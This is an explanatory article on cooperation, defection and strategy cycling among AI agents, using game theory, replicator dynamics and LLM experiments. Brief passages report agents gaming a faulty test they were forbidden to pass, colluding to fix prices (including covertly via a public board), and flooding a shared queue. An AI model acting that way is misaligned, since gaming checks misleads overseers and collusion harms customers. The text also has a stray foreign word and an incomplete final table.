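# Emergent competition and strategy cycling among AI agents in changing environments

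## Cooperation, defection and environments that change

AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most recent ones are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. When several agents use the same server, trade in the same market or edit the same code, each one's results depend on what the others do. They may cooperate for a time, then act against one another, and sometimes return to cooperation, without anyone telling them to. Research on this behaviour draws on evolutionary biology, work on machine learning with more than one learner, and game theory, which analyses choices whose outcomes depend on other parties' choices.

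Suppose two agents submit computing jobs for different customers to a server that can handle only so many requests a minute. Each agent can send a request only when it has a job ready, or it can flood the queue with repeated requests so that its own jobs get in first. Flooding helps an agent that does it alone, but if both do it, the server spends most of its effort turning requests away and few jobs from either get through. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar result in an experiment where agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. Agents with no other means of coordinating soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

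### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model this kind of choice with the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects separately to confess. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the general form. Each player cooperates or defects, and the four payoffs are the temptation T for defecting alone, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, holding back counts as cooperation, and flooding counts as defection. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

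| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by flooding. A therefore scores higher by flooding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each try only to maximize their own score end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3, which makes this a social dilemma.

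Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both agents cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by flooding. If only one floods, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by flooding too. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and mutual defection may no longer be one if the payoffs change.

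None of this requires hostility. An agent that held back on Monday and floods the queue on Tuesday may have had the same objective on both days, which was to get its customer's jobs done. Its strategy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, may also have stayed the same if the rule was "hold back until the other agent floods the queue".

### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

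Agents that share a server for a month meet thousands of times, so an agent's choice in one round can affect its payoffs in later ones. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another one (the "shadow of the future"), and that B follows a rule known as Grim, holding back until A floods once and then flooding forever. If A always holds back, its expected total is 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, or 3/(1 − p). If A always floods, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Holding back gives A at least as high a total whenever p is 1/2 or more. At p = 0.9, A expects 30 from holding back and 14 from flooding. At p = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so A does better by flooding.

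Under grim, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the early 1980s. However, an opponent can exploit its mildness by flooding and holding back in alternate rounds, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, alternating earns more than holding back every round if p is below 2/3. A later rule, win-stay lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they did not.

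The argument is undermined if both players know which round is last. Defecting in that round can't lose them any later cooperation, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. People seldom play this way. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people treat long games of known length much like open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

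Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under the folk theorem, if players value future rewards enough, then for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is a Nash equilibrium in which they cooperate in that fraction of rounds. Constant defection is one of these equilibria. Which equilibrium a group reaches depends on its history and the rules its members follow, and language-model agents have reached bad ones. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which reduced their total rewards.

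### The replicator equation

The two-player game describes a single pair. For a large population, in which agents meet at random and successful strategies spread, the most widely used tool is the replicator equation. In words, the share of a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average, and shrinks when its payoff falls below that average. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, write it in this form:

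dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

The変数 xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, from 0 to 1, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time t. The payoff fᵢ is what a user of strategy i earns on average against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … over all strategies. Because of the factor xᵢ in front, a strategy that has died out does not return. Some papers use matrix notation instead. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2018), for example, uses (Ax)ᵢ for fᵢ and xᵀAx for f̄, where A is the table of payoffs and x is the list of shares.

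Let x be the share of cooperators in the one-round game above. A cooperator earns 3 from other cooperators and 0 from defectors, so f_C = 3x. A defector earns 5 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, so f_D = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. With two strategies the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), which here equals −x(1 − x)(1 + x). This is negative for every mixture of the two strategies, so cooperators die out even if they start as 99% of the population, and the average payoff falls from almost 3 to 1.

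Repetition also changes the outcome here. In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors with p = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over a whole encounter, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Tit for tat therefore does better than defection, and takes over, if its share of the population exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If a shock pushed its share below that threshold, cooperation would break down and not recover.

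With two strategies and fixed payoffs, the share of cooperators can move in only one direction from any starting point. A population therefore needs something more, such as a third strategy or changing payoffs, to go from cooperation to defection and back, which is the simplest case of strategy cycling.

Tarnita and Traulsen object to the routine use of the equation for a different reason, which is that it assumes the game is the only reason one strategy spreads faster than another. If cooperators multiply faster for some unrelated reason, they can survive alongside defectors in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma. This objection seems to apply to AI agents too, since customers may choose an agent for its price or speed and thereby also spread the way it behaves in shared queues.

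### Three sources of change

Payoffs rarely stay fixed for long. Some changes come from outside events that the agents react to but did not cause, such as a server owner halving capacity, a holiday doubling demand, or a regulator adding a rule.

Agents also change the environment they share, and those changes affect which behaviour is most rewarding. This loop is called game-environment feedback. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) modelled it in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* with two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In both, a cooperator gave up 1 point, and the partner gained 2.0 points in the richer game and 1.2 in the poorer one. A pair played the richer game only if both had cooperated in the previous round. In simulations, neither game alone supported much cooperation, but populations quickly approached full cooperation when the two were linked this way. Defectors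 faced both retaliation from their partner and a move to the poorer game. The researchers tested all eight fixed rules under which the players' latest moves decide the next game. Cooperation evolved under only two of them, those in which mutual cooperation led to the richer game and mutual defection to the poorer.

Adaptation by the other agents can also make the world look unstable to a learner, even though the environment has not changed. Suppose A learns by keeping a running average of each action's payoff. For 100 rounds B holds back, and A's estimate for holding back settles at 3. Then B switches to flooding. Holding back now yields 0, but after 50 more rounds A's average is still 2. The server, the payoff table and A's own behavior have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while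 its own policy (the field's usual word for a strategy) and the objective environment stay fixed, because the others have updated their policies.

The technical term for this is non-stationarity. In a stationary environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result, and the proofs that single-agent learning algorithms converge depend on that property. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, explains that these proofs no longer apply when several agents learn at the same time. An "independent learner", which ignores the fact that the others are learning too, may never converge, although such learners often perform acceptably in practice. Another survey, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), mentions the name "moving-target problem", since each agent adapts to the joint behaviour of the others and thereby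 changes what they have to adapt to. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this effect from change in the environment itself and says it grows stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies.

But A may find it hard to tell whether its jobs have stopped getting through because of B's flooding, a cut in capacity or a backlog that A's own requests created. Retaliation might get B to stop, but it wouldn't restore lost capacity, and it would make a backlog worse.

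### How an agent with fixed weights can change

The learner in that example adjusts its estimates after every round. Most language-model agents do not learn this way once they are in use. Their weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, though their behaviour can still change.

The fastest route is the context, the text that the model receives before each action, including its instructions, messages from other agents and the results of earlier steps. A small difference in the context can change behavior a lot. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), the experimenters gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code that passed it. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams with a shared record of accepted work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A further experiment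 traced this to a line in the team instructions, missing from those for single agents, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When the experimenters gave that line to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. A message from a rival enters the context in the same way as that line did, although cheating on a test is not defection in a social dilemma.

An agent needs some record of past sessions to play tit for tat across them. If it writes notes to a file and reads them back later, it can respond on Thursday to what another agent did on Monday. Agents already have persistent memory in live trials such as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), where twenty researchers interacted over two weeks with agents that also had email accounts, file systems and a chat service. Copies of one model can come to behave differently as their notes accumulate.

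A model update can change every copy at once. Anthropic compared several of its own models by having groups of agents build a computer game together. Groups running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to shared files, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because the agents worked in separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 groups both shared files and got their changes accepted. Swapping one of these models for another may therefore change how a group cooperates, even if the task and instructions stay the same.

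Finally, users and developers keep the agents that do well and discard the rest, so the population can change even if no individual agent does. The replicator equation fits this case best. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts such replacement among the selection pressures on AI agents. It describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% in groups of Claude agents, began near 70% and declined in GPT-4 groups, and was often below 60% in Gemini groups. Those models are long out of date, so their ranking matters less than how much the results of the same selection process depended on the model.

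### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot align their actions to achieve it. In one demonstration, the researchers trained one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. Although neither model had anything to gain from blocking the road, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

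Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be changed to make some agent better off and none worse off. Mutual flooding of the queue qualifies, since both agents prefer 3 to 1, and so does the exhaustion of a common resource. They cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

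Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, usually carried out in secret. It can have the same structure as holding back in the queue, because each agent gives up a quick gain so that all of them do better, but collusion harms outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

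## What strategy cycling is and how to measure it

An agent cycles between strategies if it gives one up for another, later returns to the first, and does this more than once. A single return is only a recovery. The definition concerns strategies, but a log of the shared queue records only actions, and the two can come apart. Suppose both agents play tit for tat, and A floods by mistake in round 3. Writing C for holding back and D for flooding, the next rounds go like this:

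- A: C C D C D C D C
- B: C C C D C D C D

Each agent's actions now alternate indefinitely, although neither agent has changed its strategy.

To detect a change in the strategy itself, an observer has to estimate the agent's rule from successive stretches of play. A rough estimate consists of how often the agent cooperates after the other has cooperated and how often it cooperates after the other has defected. For tit for tat, these rates are 100% and 0%. If an agent's rates are 100% and 0% one week, 0% and 0% the next, and then keep alternating between those pairs, the agent is cycling.

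In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on artificial games between players with known rules, then applied it to games between language models. The classifier was about 94% accurate when 5% of the training moves were random errors. But short games often fit several rules. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, "always cooperate", tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift all fit perfectly. A single rule can also reproduce any sequence of moves if it is complicated enough, so saying that an agent changed strategy means that two simple rules describe its play better than one.

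A population cycles if the shares of agents using each strategy repeatedly leave and return to the same values, passing through the same stages in the same order, even if no individual agent changes.

### Patterns that resemble a cycle

Several other patterns also involve a switch from cooperation to defection. Here are examples from twelve rounds of the queue game.

| Pattern | A's moves | B's moves | What identifies it |
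|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | CCCDDDCCCDDD | CCCCCCCCCCCC | A repeatedly changes and returns, unprovoked |
| Random switching | CDDCCCDCDDDC | CCCCCCCCCCCC | A's last move does not help to predict its next |
| Justified retaliation | CCCCDCCCCCCC | CCCDCCCCCCCC | A defects once, right after B did |
| Last-round defection | CCCCCCCCCCCD | CCCCCCCCCCCC | A knows that round 12 is the last |
| One-way breakdown | CCCCCDDDDDDD | CCCCDCDDDDDD | Cooperation does not return |

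An agent that cooperates at random with probability p in each round switches between one round and the next with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A short random sequence can still look like cycling. Ten flips of a fair coin alternate perfectly once in 512 attempts on average, so a study with thousands of games will contain a few such sequences by chance.

Retaliation can be detected only by comparing one agent's moves with the other's. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which two agents each chose a quantity, and the experimenters made one defect in round 6 by raising its quantity to 5.625. The other agent responded with 5.0, though its most profitable response would have been about 4.7, so it gave up some profit to punish the defector. When the experimenters cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5 in round 7, the other returned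 to 3.75, the quantity that maximizes their combined profit.

A breakdown is harder to tell from a slow cycle because both look the same until cooperation returns. The two conditional rates can mislead here too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3% of the time after an opponent's defection, and compared this to the Grim rule of permanent retaliation. Tit for tat also never cooperates right after an opponent's defection but, unlike Grim, it cooperates again once the opponent has done so.

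### Last-round defection in language-model agents

An agent that follows the strategy "cooperate until the last round, then defect" does not change strategy when it defects. Affonso tested 25 models in games whose prompts stated the number of rounds. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9, and never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 99–100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, compared with the 10–20% typical of people in that round.

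Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself. But Opus 4.6 played only against fixed rules, some of which defect often, so its decline may have little to do with the approaching end. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected. Those rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in the last round if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. Gemini's sudden drop to zero can't be explained this way.

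Some models reason explicitly about the end of a game. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma reported in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running Mixtral noted that its partner had cooperated twice and that no later rounds remained, and concluded that it should defect. Other models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed end, but not to which round they are in. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt pointed it out.

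A gradual decline in cooperation is weaker evidence that agents are anticipating the end of a game. Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game with three agents and a known length of ten rounds. Cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and had collapsed by the end, but agents that stop cooperating in response to free riders would produce a similar curve. A comparison with games of hidden length would help distinguish the two explanations. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents that did not know their prisoner's dilemma would last 15 rounds cooperated 89–95% of the time through the final round. The paper's first version mistakenly compared this result with the prediction for a game of known length, which a later version corrected.

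Over many matches, last-round defection can spread to earlier rounds. *SODE* (2026) proposes recording the round in which each agent first defects, or the match length plus one if there is no defection. If that number falls from match to match, cooperation is unravelling. Analysts also need to know where each match ends, because a series of ten-round matches that all end in defection looks like a cycle with a period of ten when joined into one sequence.

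### What can happen in the long run

Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example because each strategy loses to another. Let a loss pay 0, a tie 1 and a win a, and let V be the product of the three strategies' shares. V is largest when the shares are equal and zero when any strategy has died out. From the replicator equation it follows that

d(ln V)/dt = (a − 2)(1 − 3Q),

where Q is the sum of the three products of two different shares. Q equals 1/3 when the shares are equal and is smaller otherwise, so the sign of a − 2 decides what happens.

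If a is above 2, V grows and the population spirals in towards equal shares, so the cycling is temporary. Equal shares are a fixed point, a state that the population does not leave once it is there.

If a is exactly 2, V stays constant and the population circles forever on a loop that depends on where it started. This is an example of recurrence, which means that almost every trajectory comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, though not necessarily at regular intervals. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a broad family of learning rules is recurrent in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

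If a is below 2, V shrinks and the population spirals outwards. It spends longer and longer with nearly everyone playing one strategy, then switches quickly to the next. At a = 1.5, each stay lasts about twice as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this a heteroclinic cycle. An observer could easily mistake a long stay for a fixed point. In a finite population, the rarest strategy may die out during a stay, which ends the cycle.

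A limit cycle is a loop that nearby trajectories approach, so the population returns to the same loop after a small disturbance. At a = 2, a disturbance instead moves the population to a different loop, where it stays. Limit cycles occur in some models where agents deplete and restore a shared resource.

Chaotic systems never settle or repeat, and tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. Hammond and colleagues note that chaos can become the norm in models of learning agents as the number of agents increases, but as of February 2025 they knew of no examples of it in frontier AI systems.

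A small change in conditions can also abruptly change the regime. Lowering the parameter *a* from 2.1 to 1.9 turns an inward spiral into an outward one. Hammond and colleagues list the arrival of new agents as another possible trigger. A single change of regime is not a cycle, even if it takes a group from cooperation to defection.

Real populations are noisier than these equations. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with random pairings in each round. They plotted each round's counts of rock, paper and scissors as a point in a triangle and measured the angle θ by which the point turned around the centre from one round to the next. The sum of the angles divided by 2π is the net number of cycles, and dividing that by the number of rounds gives the frequency. Random movement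 should roughly cancel out, but the groups averaged between 0.018 and 0.031 cycles per round, depending on a, or about one cycle every 32 to 56 rounds. They cycled on both sides of a = 2, and slightly faster in the second half of the session.

The method needs at least two dimensions to define a rotation. When the only strategies are cooperation and defection, the state of a shared resource can be the second dimension.

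### Why averages mislead

On average, the students in that experiment chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. This is close to the Nash equilibrium of one third each, so the averages alone would not have revealed the cycles. Similarly, *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that in a class of games that change as the players do, average play over time converges to the Nash equilibrium while the system itself never settles.

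Averaging over agents can hide even more. Suppose half the agents in a group play C, D, C, D and so on, while the other half play D, C, D, C. The cooperation rate is 50% in every round, even though every agent switches its move after every round.

Lag-one autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value in a series resembles the one before it, reveals the difference. Write xₜ = 1 if an agent cooperates in round t and 0 if it defects, and let m be its average over T rounds. Then

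ρ₁ = Σ(xₜ − m)(xₜ₊₁ − m) / Σ(xₜ − m)²,

where the upper sum has T − 1 terms and the lower one T. For an agent that alternates over ten rounds, m = 0.5 and every deviation is +0.5 or −0.5. The upper sum is 9 × (−0.25) = −2.25 and the lower one is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so ρ₁ = −0.9. It approaches −1 as the sequence gets longer. For the group's average, every deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. There is no variation left to measure. Analysts should therefore calculate the autocorrelation for each agent first and only then average the results.

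| Group, over ten rounds | Cooperation rate | Switch rate | Each agent's ρ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half play CDCD…, half DCDC… | 50% | 100% | −0.9 |
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 50% | 0% | undefined |
| All toss fair coins | about 50% | about 50% | near 0 |

Detecting slow cycles requires longer lags. For CCCDDDCCCDDD, ρ₁ is positive (about 0.42) because most moves repeat the one before. The autocorrelation is −0.75 at a lag of three rounds and 0.5 at a lag of six, which together suggest a period of six rounds.

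### The cheap-talk experiment

The most detailed evidence of alternation in language models comes from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026). Cheap talk is communication that is non-binding and does not directly affect payoffs. The study tested four small models with public weights: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. Each model played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games against a copy of itself. In one of these games, Harmony, an agent does better by choosing action A whatever the other agent does. The study presented each game in six ways, for example as business or diplomacy, and ran each version with and without messages. With 100 pairs in each condition, that made 19,200 pairs, each playing ten rounds. The agents did not know when the game would end, so last-round defection is unlikely to explain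 their behaviour.

The main measure was the switch rate S, the share of an agent's nine transitions on which it changed its action. For a long series with stable statistics, S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ₁), where p is the share of rounds in which the agent chose A. Since 2p(1 − p) cannot exceed one half, any switch rate above 50% means that ρ₁ is negative. To tell regular alternation from irregular switching, Lorè and colleagues also calculated period-two adherence:

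C = (1/(T − 2)) × the number of rounds t from 3 to T in which aₜ = aₜ₋₂ and aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t. ABABABABAB scores 1. AABBAABBAA scores 0, even though it switches four times. ABABBABABA, which alternates except for one repeated B, scores 0.75.

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched on every transition, and the median adherence was 1 for both models in every game. In Harmony, Qwen agents chose A 50.1% of the time, and 99.3% of them switched every time. The average alone can't distinguish this alternation from indecision.

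In the other condition, each agent sent the other one short sentence before each round, and both saw these messages before acting. The average switch rate across all models and games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, 71 became significantly more stable and five less stable. All five were stories about friends or colleagues. Switch rates fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Agents also earned more with messages, mainly because they settled on A together. In the prisoner's dilemma, where A is cooperation, the share of A choices rose from 59% to 82%.

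### Strategy or artefact?

The alternation has no obvious strategic reason. Two agents that always choose A in Harmony each earn 5 points per round. They average 2.5 if they alternate in step and 2 if they alternate out of step. Both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of Qwen's 600 Harmony pairs.

Lorè and colleagues also argue against reciprocity. Two tit-for-tat players can alternate only out of step, as in the queue example, but 73.4% of those 591 pairs alternated in step. This does not rule out every reaction to the partner, since agents that always did the opposite of what their partner had just done would alternate in step if they began with the same action. But they would never switch if they began with different actions, so that rule cannot explain the 26.6% of pairs that alternated out of step. The rule "do the opposite of what you did last time" fits both groups. If the agents followed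 it, they kept the same strategy while their actions cycled.

Language models show a similar bias toward switching even when no strategy is involved. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, to simulate coin flips. At higher temperatures (settings that make output more random), most models switched between heads and tails about 5 times in 8 flips, compared with an average of 3.5 for a fair coin. The bias persisted when the models simulated a random walk or assigned patients to treatments. However, formatting 

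strongly affected how often models switched. Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters and 38% when it ran them together.

Lorè and colleagues did not test whether formatting had a similar effect in their games. The actions were always called A and B, in that order, and the history always had the same layout. They acknowledge that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action would fit their results. But the coin-flip bias can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma has it too but switched only about 32% of the time in the games without messages.

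Their follow-up experiments gave mixed evidence on how much the agents responded to their partners, but the agents were not ignoring them altogether. When they replayed Qwen's decisions with different text before the final prompt, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points, so part of the effect did not depend on what the message said. But the same sentences increased switching by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner. In all four models, the effect of a selfish or cooperative message also depended on what the partner had just done, although this was weakest in Qwen.

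In another experiment, the researchers removed a component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones. Switching in the prisoner's dilemma with messages rose from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident in each choice as it alternated, which suggests that random sampling was not the cause. The researchers did not remove a random component of the same kind for comparison, so the result does not show that the effect is specific to this component.

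The alternation in Qwen and Granite looks more like an artefact than a strategy. Swapping the labels, reversing the order of the options and showing the history as totals instead of a list would test this directly. Affonso randomized the labels and their order, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept cooperating with opponents that had just cooperated. Near-perfect alternation is therefore probably not a general feature of language models, though Affonso tested much larger models and did not measure switch rates.

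## Cycles driven by a shared resource

A shared resource can produce cycles that payoffs explain, unlike the alternation in the cheap-talk experiment, which had no obvious payoff behind it. If defection depletes the resource, cooperation restores it, and its condition determines which strategy has the higher payoff, a population can go from cooperation to defection and back without any outside event.

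Work on these cycles starts from the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 term for the ruin of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more. Hardin thought this ruin was inevitable. Game theorists who modelled it usually kept the payoffs fixed while the resource ran down. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues let the payoffs change with the resource in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (2016).

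### A resource that changes the payoffs

Let x be the share of cooperators, as before, and let n be the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). Each extreme has its own payoff table, and in between the payoffs are a weighted average of the two. At n = 0.25, for instance, the depleted table counts for three quarters. Two equations describe how x and n change together:

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

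dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

The equation for x is the replicator equation for two strategies, except that the payoffs f_C and f_D depend on n as well as x. The constant ε sets how fast the resource changes relative to behaviour, so when ε is small, behaviour changes much faster than the resource. In the equation for n, cooperators restore the resource at rate θ and defectors deplete it at rate 1, so n rises when x is above 1/(1 + θ) and falls when x is below it. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1 and slows its movement near both ends.

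In their main example, Weitz and colleagues use the queue game's payoffs for the rich state and swap the two rows for the depleted state.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich state:** cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| **Rich state:** defect | 5 | 1 |
| **Depleted state:** cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| **Depleted state:** defect | 3 | 0 |

Cooperators earn more when the resource is depleted, but x responds only to the difference between the two strategies' payoffs, so subtracting 4 points from every payoff in the depleted state would leave the dynamics unchanged. The shared queue would fit this model if n stood for spare capacity and some rule, such as the operator blocking agents whose requests keep failing, reversed the payoffs when the server was nearly jammed.

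In the rich state, as in the queue game, cooperation has an advantage of −(1 + x). In the depleted state the two strategies' payoffs change places and the advantage is 1 + x. Weighting the two by n and 1 − n gives

f_C − f_D = (1 + x)(1 − 2n).

Cooperation therefore has the higher payoff whenever n is below 1/2, whatever the other agents do. With θ = 2 and ε = 1, the equations become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n) and dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1). Both rates are zero at the balance point, x = 1/3 and n = 1/2.

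A population that starts anywhere else, with both strategies present and n strictly between 0 and 1, circles the balance point forever. To see why, take the quantity

H = n(1 − n) · x(1 − x)/(1 + x)².

The change in n contributes (1 − 2n)(3x − 1) to the rate of change of ln H, and the change in x contributes −(1 − 2n)(3x − 1). These cancel, so H stays constant. H has its maximum, 1/32, at the balance point and is zero at the edges, so each orbit is a closed loop. As in rock-paper-scissors with a win worth exactly 2, these loops are not limit cycles.

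### One full turn

Suppose a third of the agents cooperate and the resource is down to n = 0.1. Cooperation now has a higher payoff than defection, so cooperators become more common. Once they exceed a third of the population, the resource starts to recover.

When the resource reaches 0.5, cooperators make up 82% of the population. Defection then yields a higher payoff than cooperation, so cooperators' share starts to fall. The resource keeps improving while more than a third of the agents cooperate, and peaks at 0.9, when their share has dropped back to a third.

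The resource and the share of cooperators now both decline. When the resource is back at 0.5, only about 5% of agents cooperate, and cooperation starts to yield a higher payoff than defection again. But there are too few cooperators to stop the depletion, which continues until the resource is at 0.1 and cooperators are back to a third of agents.

Cooperation thus peaks about a quarter of a cycle before the resource does and begins to fall while the resource is still improving. An observer who watches only the resource would notice the decline in cooperation late. Averages would not reveal the cycling, because over a full cycle x averages exactly 1/3 and n averages exactly 1/2, the same values as in a population that stays at the balance point.

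No agent needs a new objective at any stage of the turn. Each one adopts whatever currently earns more.

### When the swings shrink and when they grow

The closed loops depend on the exact symmetry of the two payoff tables. We can break that symmetry by keeping the payoffs in the rich state fixed and varying those in the depleted state, which we mark with the subscript 0. In the depleted state, an agent gains a = R₀ − T₀ by cooperating when everyone else cooperates, and b = S₀ − P₀ by cooperating when everyone else defects. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe b as the incentive to lead an environmental movement and a as the incentive to follow one. In the symmetric example, a = 2 and b = 1. For now, we assume both are positive.

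The advantage of cooperation is then

g = (1 − n)(ax + b(1 − x)) − n(1 + x).

The resource still stands still only at x = 1/3. Setting g to zero there puts the balance point at n = (a + 2b)/(a + 2b + 4). What happens after a small disturbance depends on how g responds to extra cooperators. Its slope with respect to x is (1 − n)(a − b) − n, and at the balance point this equals

3(a − 2b)/(a + 2b + 4).

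If a < 2b, the slope is negative. A few extra cooperators make cooperation less profitable, so their number shrinks and the population spirals inward to the balance point. If a > 2b, extra cooperators make cooperation more profitable, so their number grows and the population spirals outward. The resource itself adds no damping, because its rate of change near the balance point depends only on x. With b = 1 and ε = 1, small swings shrink by about 38% with each turn of the spiral if a = 1, and grow by about 39% if a = 3.

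Weitz and colleagues proved that the outward spiral approaches a heteroclinic cycle around the four corners rather than a limit cycle. Nearly everyone cooperates while the resource is rich, then nearly everyone defects while it is still rich, the resource runs down, cooperators return while it is depleted, and it recovers. They call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. In the long run, each stay near a given corner lasts a/(2b) times as long as the last stay there. At a = 3 and b = 1 that factor is 1.5, so after ten turns each period of depletion lasts more than 50 times as long.

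If a or b is negative, the cycle disappears. The table gives the outcomes for the rich-state payoffs and θ = 2 used above.

| Depleted state | Outcome |
|---|---|
| a > 0, b > 0 | Cycles that shrink, persist or grow |
| a < 0, b > 0 | Resource settles above zero if −a < 2b; otherwise it runs out, although some agents still cooperate |
| a > 0, b < 0 | Defectors take over and the resource runs out |
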